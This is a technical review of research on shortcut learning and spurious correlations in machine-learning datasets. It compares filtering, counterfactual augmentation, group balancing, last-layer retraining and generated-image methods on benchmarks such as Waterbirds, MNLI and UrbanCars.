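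The method depended on the small network's limits. When a large network supplied the weights, the results were worse on all three tests. To see why, the researchers tried to identify the images with planted cues from the weights alone. They were about 91% accurate with the small network's weights and 70% accurate with the large network's. Because 70% of the images had no planted cue, the second result is no better than guessing that none of them did.

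However, there is no general way to choose the right size for the small network. The method helped less on easy pairs such as frogs and ships, possibly because even the small network could learn some real differences between them. The planted cues were also much simpler than the objects, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a shortcut too complicated for the small network.

A narrow gap between the small and large networks can be a warning that the data contains a shortcut. On handwritten digits with a colour cue, the small network scored 97.0% and the large one 99.9%, but without the cue the large network's accuracy fell to 38.4%. A narrow gap can also mean that the task is easy. When both networks trained on ordinary digits, the small one still scored 90.8%.

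### Generating new examples to replace the deleted ones

Deleting examples leaves less data to learn from. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) made up for this by training GPT-2, an early text generator, to write new sentence pairs. They used RoBERTa-large to discard pairs whose labels looked wrong, then built a dataset from the rest in batches. Before each batch, they used the z-statistic to find the features most strongly associated with each label in the data accepted so far, and they rejected new pairs that would strengthen those associations.

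Unlike AFLite, this method needs a list of suspected shortcuts. Wu and colleagues chose single words and two-word phrases, sentence length, word overlap and the predictions of a model given only the hypothesis. The generator had learned SNLI's shortcuts so well that the filter would have rejected about 85% of its output, so they trained it further to avoid the kinds of examples the filter rejects.

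One version of the method filtered both the original and the generated pairs. For MNLI, this produced 744,200 examples, up from 382,702. BERT's accuracy on all of HANS, including the pairs whose hypothesis does follow from the premise, rose from 54.4% to 67.7%. For SNLI, accuracy on the test pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong rose from 80.3% to 82.8%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 90.5% to 88.1%. Another version, which kept all of MNLI and filtered only the generated pairs, raised HANS accuracy less, to 62.6%, but improved ordinary accuracy by about a point.

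These results don't show how much of the improvement came from filtering and how much from having nearly twice as much data, because the baseline used only the original examples. BERT may also have benefited from the judgement of the larger RoBERTa model that checked the new pairs. Larger models benefited less, with an average gain across five difficult tests of 2.3 points for RoBERTa-base and 1.2 for RoBERTa-large.

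### Should designers delete the easy examples or the hard ones?

In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) found cases where the hard examples teach the shortcut, contrary to the assumption behind AFLite that the easy ones do. They drew a line through 100 CIFAR-10 images of one class, 0.2% of the training set, then tested the network on images of another class with the same line. The network almost never confused the two classes when the 100 training images were the easiest of their class, but it put nearly every test image in the wrong class when they were the hardest. This is probably because the network can classify an easy image by the object itself, without relying on the line, while on a hard image the line may be the quickest way to reduce the error.

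The pattern held in photographs of faces. In the training data, 10% of the men wore glasses and none of the women did, so the network tended to misclassify women with glasses. Deleting the hardest tenth of the images of men with glasses largely fixed this, but deleting up to 97% of those images, starting from the easiest, did not help.

Here the designers don't need to know about the glasses, because the cue is weak enough that images with glasses are spread evenly from easy to hard. Deleting the hardest images overall therefore removes the harmful ones too. With a strong shortcut, this would backfire. On Waterbirds, the background makes most images easy, and the hardest ones are mainly the anti-shortcut examples that the network needs. Mulchandani and Kim therefore used labels for the background and deleted the hardest images only from those where background and bird agreed. This raised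 worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut feature where the model does worst, from 74.8% to 90.9%. On MNLI, where the shortcut was negation words, it rose from 65.9% to 75.9%.

Whether to delete easy or hard examples thus depends on why they are easy or hard, which a single score does not reveal. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested this on ten datasets. They kept the 40% of examples on which a trained model's predictions were furthest from the correct label, and compared this with keeping a random 40%. Worst-group accuracy was higher on six datasets, the same on one and lower on three:

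| Dataset | Hardest 40% | Random 40% | Easiest 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.6% | 58.2% | 30.2% |
| MNLI | 46.0% | 60.5% | 46.0% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 38.3% | 58.9% | 79.0% |

Keeping the hardest examples usually weakened the correlation between shortcut and label, but didn't reliably produce a better model. Another experiment, on two of the datasets, kept the number of examples from each combination of label and shortcut fixed and varied only which examples were kept. Models trained on the hardest examples did no better than models trained on random ones, and sometimes did worse. Hard examples include mislabelled and very unusual ones, so a dataset can have a weaker shortcut and still be poor for learning the intended rule. *DROP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) likewise warns that existing methods for shrinking datasets can produce highly biased classifiers.

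Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, explain why ordinary difficulty scores mostly measure the shortcut. In a simplified network, they prove that early in training the shortcut alone decides which examples have high error if

*s* × (2α − 1) > *c*

where *s* and *c* are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, and α is the spurious ratio. In the toy set from the first section, α is 0.9, so the condition holds once the shortcut is more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature. If α is 0.5, it can never hold.

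The method therefore gives each example two scores. One network trains with extra weight on whatever is easiest for it to learn, so it learns mainly the shortcut. A second network then trains to correct the first, which pushes it towards the core features. An example's average error in the first network measures how hard its shortcut is, and its average error in the second measures how hard its core features are. The method first keeps the examples with high error in the first network, then adds others whose core features range in difficulty.

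With 10% of the training data, the two-score method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 91.9%, from 81.2% with all the data. Selecting examples by a single difficulty score did nearly as well, at 88.1%. But on UrbanCars, a set of car images with misleading backgrounds, keeping the hardest 10% by the single score gave 28.5%, compared with 51.1% for a random 10% and 84.3% for the two-score method. On the two other image datasets tested, the two-score method also beat training on all the data.

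The two-score method needs no labels for the shortcut, but it assumes that the network learns the shortcut before the core features. This assumption fits a shortcut such as a background that agrees with the label in most images. It fits less well with the glasses in Mulchandani and Kim's face images, where the glasses were too rare to make the examples containing them stand out as easy.

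## Does adding minimally edited counterexamples work?

Unlike filtering, which only selects from existing examples, counterfactual augmentation adds new ones, made by editing the originals just enough to change their labels. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to make such edits to film reviews and natural language inference pairs. The edited text had to fit the new label, remain coherent and contain no unnecessary changes.

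An invented pair shows the idea:

- Positive: "A horror film set in a lighthouse. The script is sharp, and I was gripped to the end."
- Negative: "A horror film set in a lighthouse. The script is clumsy, and I was bored to the end."

The words "horror", "lighthouse" and "script" each appear once with each label. Suppose that 40 reviews in a dataset contain "horror" and 30 of them are negative, so the word alone predicts the label 75% of the time. If workers edit all 40 to reverse their labels but leave "horror" in place, the dataset has 80 such reviews, 40 of each label, and the word alone no longer predicts the label, even if nobody suspected it in advance. Combinations of unedited words also balance out within each pair, so nobody has to test millions of them.

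### The original results

Workers took about five minutes to revise a review and earned $0.65 for it. The training set had 1,707 original reviews and one revised copy of each. Kaushik and colleagues compared models trained on this set with models trained on the same number of original reviews. One was a support vector machine (SVM), a simple linear classifier that looks only at which words occur:

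| Training reviews | SVM, original tests | SVM, revised tests | BERT, original tests | BERT, revised tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 revised | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The linear model trained on the original reviews treated "horror" as a strong sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. It stopped doing so when the revised reviews were added to the training data.

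The gains on revised reviews are weak evidence because the same editing process produced the training and test reviews. A model could have learned the editors' habits, and BERT could tell original from revised reviews 77.3% of the time. The gains on text from other sources are stronger evidence. Training on original and revised reviews together, rather than on an equal number of original reviews, raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Across five kinds of model and these three test sets, adding revised reviews helped in 14 of 15 comparisons.

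For natural language inference, workers separately edited the premise and the hypothesis of each SNLI pair to fit each of the other two labels, producing four new pairs per original. Adding these pairs to the training data weakened the hypothesis-only shortcut. A model that saw only hypotheses scored 60.2% on ordinary SNLI pairs after training on 8,300 original examples, but 44.0% after training on 8,300 augmented ones. Always giving the most common label scores 34.7%. Augmentation raised BERT's accuracy on pairs with revised premises from 44.6% to 64.6%, but lowered its accuracy on original pairs from 77.8% to 73.5%. Kaushik and colleagues did not test the inference models on pairs from another source.

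### A causal account

In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020), the researchers used a small linear model to explain the gains. One feature affects the label. A second has no effect on it but shares a hidden cause with the first. A small budget, for instance, might make a film more likely to be horror and also more likely to be badly acted. If a regression sees both features perfectly, it gives the second a weight of zero. If it sees the first with some measurement error, part of the weight moves to the second. When every coefficient and every other variance in the model is 1, the weights are:

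valid feature: 3 / (3 + 2*v*)

other feature: *v* / (3 + 2*v*)

where *v* is the variance of the measurement error. With no error the weights are 1 and 0. When *v* is 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, and when *v* is 3 they are equal. The researchers argue that a network's imperfect representation of a text acts like measurement error. Editing changes the valid feature without changing the hidden cause, which breaks the link between the second feature and the label. The second feature's weight then returns to zero however large the error is.

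They concede that applying this model to real text is speculative, but it does suggest a test. If editors change the words that matter, replacing those words with random ones in the training data should reduce accuracy most on new kinds of text. For the SVM, this cut accuracy by about 11 percentage points on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp. Replacing all the other words cut it by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. BERT fit the pattern less well, losing 31.4 points on Yelp when the edited words were replaced and 13.6 when the other words were. Replacing words chosen by automatic measures of importance did not produce the pattern.

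Human edits also worked better than edits made by the software of the time. BERT scored 83.3% on Amazon reviews after training on human edits and 80.0% after training on the same number of original reviews. It scored between 61.8% and 78.4% when the extra reviews came from one of four automatic methods for reversing a text's sentiment, depending on the method.

So editors do seem to change words that matter. But a model can still fail if editors rarely change other words that matter.

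### Comparisons with ordinary data

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained separate RoBERTa models for natural language inference on the 8,300 augmented examples, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, and on just the 1,700 originals that the workers had edited. They then tested each model on MNLI, whose sentences come from a wider range of sources than SNLI's. The model trained on the augmented set did better than the one trained on the 1,700 originals, but no better than the one trained on the same number of ordinary examples.

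The model trained on augmented data did worse than both of the others on one test, which adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis without changing the correct label. On HANS, all the models scored below 3%.

Huang and colleagues suggest that there was no gain on MNLI because the augmented set was less varied than the ordinary one. An edited copy repeats most of its original, so the augmented set contained only 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

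A fair comparison also has to allow for cost, since an edit may be cheaper than a new example. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, studied this with BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Workers changed a few words of a question to reverse its answer, and the researchers encouraged edits that RoBERTa found hard. If a new question costs 1 unit, an edit costs *r*, and each cluster holds one new question and its edits, then

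budget = (1 + (*c* − 1) × *r*) × number of clusters

where *c* is the number of questions in a cluster. With a budget of 1,500 and clusters of four, edits that cost as much as new questions give 375 clusters, or 1,500 questions. If an edit costs a third as much, the same budget buys 750 clusters, or 3,000 questions.

When edits cost the same as new questions, the size of the clusters made no difference on two of the three test sets. When edits cost 60% as much or less, models trained on clusters did better, by about 9% on questions that experts had edited and 4.5% on questions from another dataset. The advantage therefore depended on getting more examples for the money. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question and guessed that a new one would cost about $0.60. However, Huang and colleagues cite work on natural language inference in which editing an example took about as long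 as writing a new one, which would remove the advantage.

### Valid features that nobody edits

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains these mixed results with an example. The premise describes a lady and her two children eating a pizza. An editor turns the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears once with each label, just as "horror" did in the film reviews. Changing "two" to "three" would also make the hypothesis false, but training on this pair doesn't teach a model to use the number and may teach the model to ignore it.

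In their toy model, the label shifts the average value of every feature, both valid and spurious. An ideal edit moves all the valid features to their averages for the opposite label and leaves the spurious ones unchanged. A linear model trained on the originals and these edits gives the spurious features zero weight. If the edits move only some of the valid features, the model also gives the rest zero weight, since nothing in the data distinguishes them from spurious ones.

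Partial editing can be worse than no editing. Joshi and He analyze a case in which the valid and spurious features are equally informative. Let *m* be the share of the valid features' strength that the edits cover, with strength measured as the squared size of the shift. They report that adding the edited examples does harm if *m* is below about 0.77. Solving the model as they define it gives a lower threshold of 0.5, because the error relative to the ideal model is 1/6 without the edited examples and (1 − *m*) / (2 × (1 + *m*)) with them. By either threshold, edits that cover only a quarter of the valid features' strength make the model worse.

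To test this on real data, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type. The baseline was 1,400 ordinary examples. Each column below shows accuracy on one type of edit:

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Negation changed | Quantity changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% | 74.4% |
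| Word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% | 69.9% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% | 66.3% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% | 71.3% |

Training on one narrow type of edit improved accuracy on that type and reduced it on the others shown here, as the toy model predicts. Training on replaced phrases, a broader category that overlaps with the others, caused smaller reductions. The effect was much weaker on BoolQ, where only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits, and training on replaced words even raised accuracy on changed quantities from 61.0% to 70.8%. A lot of ordinary data may keep a model from neglecting unedited features.

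Edits can also add shortcuts. An easy way to make a hypothesis false is to insert "not", and SNLI hypotheses with negation words were already mostly contradictions. The edits made this imbalance worse, which probably explains why Huang and colleagues found lower accuracy on MNLI pairs where the hypothesis contains a negation but is not a contradiction. Accuracy on these pairs was 55.7% after training on the edited data and 63.3% with ordinary data. The edits also strengthened the link between word overlap and entailment.

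### Would more varied edits help?

If this explanation is right, training on more varied edits should improve generalisation even when the number of examples stays the same. Joshi and He held the training set at 1,400 examples and added one type of edit at a time, and accuracy on MNLI rose with the number of types. Collecting more edits from the same workers helped less. The augmented SNLI data gave better results than ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples, perhaps because the workers kept making the same kinds of change. With BERT, augmented and ordinary data gave almost the same accuracy on MNLI (60.2% and 59.7%), but with the better-trained RoBERTa, augmented data gave lower accuracy (70.0% against 73.8%).

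One response is to relax the rule that edits must be minimal. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger and more natural changes to reviews, and in some settings the resulting reviews were better training data than human edits.

*CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) gets its variety from existing text. For each training example, a search model looks through millions of passages for one that resembles the example but has the opposite label. GPT-3, an early large language model, then rewrites the example using words from that passage. The researchers added 1,700 such edits to the full set of film reviews and trained DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT:

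| Added to the original reviews | Tweets | Short film reviews (SST2) | Yelp | Reviews edited by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.3% | 84.6% | 90.0% | 81.4% |
| Human edits | 75.8% | 88.2% | 91.3% | 86.7% |
| GPT-3 edits without the search | 75.9% | 88.4% | 92.3% | 83.4% |
| CORE edits | 78.1% | 90.8% | 92.0% | 84.6% |

CORE did better than human edits on the three sets of natural text, even though about 41% of its edited reviews had the wrong label. These reviews made up only about 7% of the training data, so their errors affected roughly 3% of all labels. Human edits did better on the last test, a contrast set of test examples that experts had minimally edited.

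The inference results fit the diversity explanation more closely. Without the search, GPT-3 changed a negation about twice as often as CORE did (1,400 times versus 691). Adding those edits to MNLI lowered accuracy on HANS from 68.2% to 64.4%, while CORE's edits raised it to 72.6%. On most other inference tests, CORE changed accuracy by one percentage point or less.

This still doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. CORE's search for film reviews drew on Amazon and Yelp reviews, so its edits added vocabulary from outside the original dataset, including from one of the test domains. However, when Dixit and colleagues added 1,700 Amazon film reviews as a control, accuracy fell on all three sets of natural text, so new vocabulary alone was not enough to improve it.

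### Edited answers for reward models

Developers now use the same idea on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training and can learn to prefer long or neatly formatted ones. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method that adds two kinds of pairs to the human preference data.

For the first kind of pair, a language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to be better or worse on one of them, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. These edits can create a new shortcut, because a clearer answer may also be longer. The second kind of pair is meant to remove that shortcut by attaching two existing answers to an unrelated question and labeling them a tie. Neither answer helps with the new question, so training penalizes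 the reward model for preferring the longer one.

On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers, Crome raised average accuracy by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. Its designers did not have to list any shortcuts, but they relied on the language model to list the qualities that matter, so the problem that Joshi and He identified could return if the model leaves some out.

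### Editing the input instead of the training data

If the shortcut is known, a user can edit it in the input at test time without changing the model. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) makes one copy of the input for each value of the shortcut, runs the model on every copy and takes a weighted average of the predictions. These edits change the shortcut and keep the content that determines the label, which is the reverse of the edits above.

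In one task, a model judges whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and the input ends with the user's opinion. The researchers trained six open models of 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on data in which 95% of the incorrect solutions, but only 5% of the correct ones, came with "I think this solution is incorrect". Under their assumptions, that sentence always lowers the model's log-odds that a solution is correct by log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. If every solution gets the same set of opinions with the same weights, the opinions no longer affect how the model ranks the solutions.

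They then reversed the correlation in the test data. The second task was to tell attorneys from paralegals in short biographies, with gender as the shortcut. The scores below are the probability that the model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Task | What the model learned to predict | No edits | Averaged over edits | Trained on balanced data |
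|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Whole text | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Maths | Answer only | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Occupation | Whole text | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Occupation | Answer only | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Without edits, the models followed the shortcut almost completely on the maths task. Averaging also helped models that had no special training on these tasks, raising the maths score from 0.11 to 0.61. But averaging works only when the user knows the shortcut and all its values and can edit them cleanly. Editing the opinions was easy, but editing the biographies required a language model.

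The model still relies on the shortcut, so the averaged score measures what else it had learned. In three of the four rows, training on balanced data gave a score about as good or slightly worse, which suggests that those models had learned the intended task about equally well with the shortcut present. In the fourth row, the maths task with training on the answer only, balanced data raised the score from 0.68 to 0.79, so removing the shortcut from training seems to have made the models better at judging the mathematics.

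## Does balancing the groups in a dataset work?

Group balancing is for shortcuts that the designers already know about. They label each training example for the shortcut, sort the examples into groups by label and shortcut feature, and make every group count equally. The standard test case is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, which gave 4,795 training images in four groups:

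| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

A model that used only the background would get 95% of these images right but every waterbird on land and every landbird on water wrong, so its worst-group accuracy would be 0%. With ordinary training, a real network got every training image right and averaged 97.3% on test images, but scored only 60.0% on its worst group. It had fitted the exceptions in the training set without learning a rule that worked on new exceptions.

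### Three ways to balance

Subsampling discards images until every group is the same size as the smallest, which leaves 56 images in each, or 224 in total. Reweighting keeps all the images but draws from each group equally often during training, so each image of a waterbird on land is drawn about 62 times as often as each image of a landbird on land.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) changes what training tries to minimise. If L*g*(θ) is the average error on the training examples in group *g* for a model with weights θ, group DRO looks for the weights that give

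min over θ of [ max over *g* of L*g*(θ) ]

Suppose the errors in the four groups are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. A change to the model that lowers the last to 0.7 and raises the others by 0.1 each would increase the balanced average from 0.375 to 0.4. This would be worse under reweighting, which minimizes that average, but better under group DRO, which minimizes the largest error. Group DRO keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high error during training, and multiplies each example's effect on the model by its group's weight.

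Group DRO has little effect once a network fits every training example, because the worst group's training error is then close to zero too. On the CelebA set of celebrity faces, group DRO and ordinary training both scored 41.1% on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a strong penalty on large weights, which stopped the network from memorising the training set. Group DRO then reached 86.7%, while ordinary training fell to 37.8% because fitting the common groups reduced its accuracy on the rare one.

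Reweighting has a similar weakness. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, point out that a linear classifier trained for long enough on separable data reaches the same max-margin solution whatever positive weights the examples have. Subsampling can change that solution by removing some of the examples that determine it. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that subsampling can reduce worst-group error when the data have heavy tails, because a large group then contains more extreme examples than a small one, and the extreme examples set the boundary.

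### Plain balancing against more elaborate methods

Idrissi and colleagues compared these methods on four datasets. In MNLI, the shortcut was that negation words suggest a contradiction. In CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, it was whether a comment mentioned an identity such as a religion. For each method, they tried 50 combinations of training settings and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set:

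| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Reweighting by label only | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Reweighting by group | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Subsampling by group | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Plain balancing did about as well as group DRO except on MNLI. Subsampling took about an eighth of the time per pass through the data. Reweighting by label, which does not require identifying the shortcut, achieved over half of the average gain from reweighting by group.

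Ordinary training did far better on Waterbirds here than in the earlier study, mainly because the researchers chose the settings by worst-group accuracy. When they chose them by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the method. Ordinary training and group DRO differed by only 7 points, so group labels helped more in choosing a model than in training it.

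MNLI may be an exception because only about 7% of its pairs contain one of the negation words. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that full balancing is too drastic for such a mild shortcut. Subsampling all six groups to the size of the smallest leaves about 9,100 of 206,000 pairs, so the model loses most of what it could have learned about inference. Reweighting can also overcorrect, and in experiments by Sagawa and colleagues it did slightly worse on MNLI than ordinary training.

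### Retraining only the last layer

Subsampling reached 89.1% on Waterbirds, which is surprising because the model trained on only 224 images. But the network had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of birds, so it may have only needed to learn which of its existing features to use.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this idea in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. An image classifier's earlier layers turn the image into a list of features, and its last layer takes a weighted sum of those features to choose a label. The researchers trained a network on the unbalanced data in the ordinary way, froze everything except the last layer, and trained a new last layer on a small set with groups of equal size. This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 65.9% to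 74.7% on MNLI. The MNLI result is also better than the one from subsampling, perhaps because the earlier layers could still learn from all the data.

A new last layer can only combine features that the network already computes, so the ordinary network must have contained good information about the birds and given it too little weight. In another test, the researchers trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on normal test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on balanced data scored 94.7% on the grey images, so balancing had barely improved the network's ability to recognise birds.

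Balancing the groups in Waterbirds made the network rely less on the shortcut and more on the intended rule. But the network already had most of what it needed for that rule, so the experiment is weak evidence that balancing makes a model learn a general algorithm it lacks.

Pretraining doesn't explain every case. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with an easy digit (0 or 1) in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label, the networks used only the digit and scored 0% on images where the halves disagreed. With a new last layer, the same networks could still classify the bottom half accurately when it showed a 7 or 9, or a coat or dress. They were less accurate when it showed a car or truck, unless the halves disagreed in at least 1% of the training images.

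In a harder case, the network had not learned the intended feature well enough for a new last layer to use it. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in small photographs, after adding four cues, such as a coloured border, that each matched the label 95% of the time. The network's average accuracy was 99.2%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 0%. Editing the training images to make all four cues random, then retraining the whole network, raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone. Retraining only the last layer on edited images raised it to 19.0%. Removing the shortcuts made this network learn something new, but the experiment doesn't show whether it learned a general way to recognise cats and dogs.

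Retraining the last layer also leaves the shortcut feature in the earlier layers, so the new last layer may still use it. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) ran tests that included medical data and found that the method can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*).

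### What if nobody has labelled the shortcut?

Group labels don't have to be perfect. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment but replaced the gender labels with labels for lipstick and four unrelated attributes, such as smiling. This produced 64 groups, but group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% using the gender labels and 37.8% for ordinary training.

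Balancing only works if somebody has labelled a feature closely related to the shortcut. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, which networks use as a shortcut. When the researchers put a similar watermark on every test image, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, partly because the network mistook other objects for cartons. Nobody could have balanced the data for the watermark before knowing about it.

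Some methods try to infer the groups from a model's mistakes. "Just train twice" trains one model briefly, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong, on the assumption that these are mostly anti-shortcut examples. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, it averaged 74.1%, barely more than the 73.5% for ordinary training. Alavi notes that two different causal processes can produce exactly the same training data but differ in which feature will remain reliable, so a method needs some information from outside the data to tell them apart.

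### Removing one shortcut when there are two

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to study images with two known shortcuts. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each image also has a city or country background and an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both mislead in only 0.25% of the images. The researchers subsampled the data using labels for one shortcut, the other, or both. The table gives accuracy on test images, calculated from the drops they report:

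| Training data | Usual mix | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not balanced | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Balanced for background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Balanced for object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Balanced for both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

Balancing for the object nearly eliminated errors caused by the object, but the drop in accuracy caused by a misleading background became 3.9 times as large. Balancing for the background had the reverse effect. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, where hitting one mole makes another pop up.

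Methods that guess the groups had the same problem. After one pass through the data, an ordinary network relied mostly on the background, so "just train twice" reduced the accuracy drop from a misleading background but increased the drop from a misleading object. When the first model trained for two passes, the effects reversed.

A model can get worse on these images without giving the remaining shortcut any more weight. Alavi proved this for a simplified linear model, in which an image's margin is

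margin = core feature + remaining shortcuts that agree with the label − remaining shortcuts that disagree

and the model is right when the margin is above zero. Suppose the car has a strength of 4, the background 6 and the object 3. If only the background misleads, the margin is 4 + 3 − 6 = 1, and the model is right. Removing the object shortcut changes the margin to 4 − 6 = −2, and the model is wrong. The object had been helping the car outvote the background. When both mislead, however, the margin improves from −5 to −2. In this model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy on particular groups.

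The UrbanCars results partly fit this account. Balancing for the object barely changed accuracy when the background and the object were both misleading. But if the only change were that the network could no longer rely on the object, accuracy when only the background was misleading should have landed between 28.4% and 82.3%, and it fell almost to the bottom of that range. The network probably also learned less about cars, because balancing for one shortcut left only about 800 of the 8,000 training images, and the background still matched the car in 95% of those.

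Alavi's rule also suggests that designers can remove the strongest shortcuts first and stop once the core feature outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined. In the example, removing the background leaves the car with a strength of 4 and the object with 3, so the model gets every group right even though one shortcut remains. To rank the shortcuts, Alavi randomises one at a time and measures how far the model's output moves. Counting changed predictions is less reliable. In a test with eight cues, changing one rarely altered the prediction because the others outweighed it, and counting changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs.

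Alavi also tried this on photographs, using a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but it raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising the watermark too raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

### Generating images for the small groups

Balancing UrbanCars for both shortcuts reduced the drops in accuracy, but accuracy on the usual mix fell to 71.1%. UrbanCars has 4,000 training images per class, according to the supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma*, so the rarest groups have about 10 images each, and balancing all eight groups leaves about 80 images in total. Each additional two-valued shortcut doubles the number of groups and makes the rarest ones even smaller.

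One way to balance the groups is to generate the missing images. In *DDB*, Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025) start with the images that an ordinary model classifies most confidently, since these usually come from the large groups. A segmentation model finds the bird, and an image generator replaces it with a bird of the other class on the same background, so a landbird on land becomes a waterbird on land. The researchers then retrain the model with the new images and report better worst-group accuracy than earlier methods on several benchmarks.

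The method doesn't need labels for the background, but someone has to specify which object matters. It also uses the ordinary model to filter out bad images, keeping a new image only if the model's confidence in the old label is low enough and the replaced region contributes enough to the new label. This should work if the model already recognises birds to some extent, as it did in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments. A model that relied only on the background would reject good images along with bad ones.

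Alavi's results depended heavily on the quality of the edited images. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 74.1% with ordinary training, 80.0% when an image generator replaced the backgrounds, and 94.0% when the backgrounds were replaced with exact edits. In the datasets where Alavi could check, only 14–43% of the generated edits that passed the filter had changed the background. Edits that change the bird but keep its label are worse. In the version with a watermark, when Alavi randomised only the background and introduced this error into 5% of the edits, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

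### When the list of shortcuts is incomplete

In medicine, even listing the shortcuts is difficult. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) gives the example of a collapsed lung. Many X-rays of the condition come from patients who already have a chest drain, so a model can learn to detect the drain and then miss untreated patients. Hospitals also record different information about their scans, which makes it impractical to label every cue.

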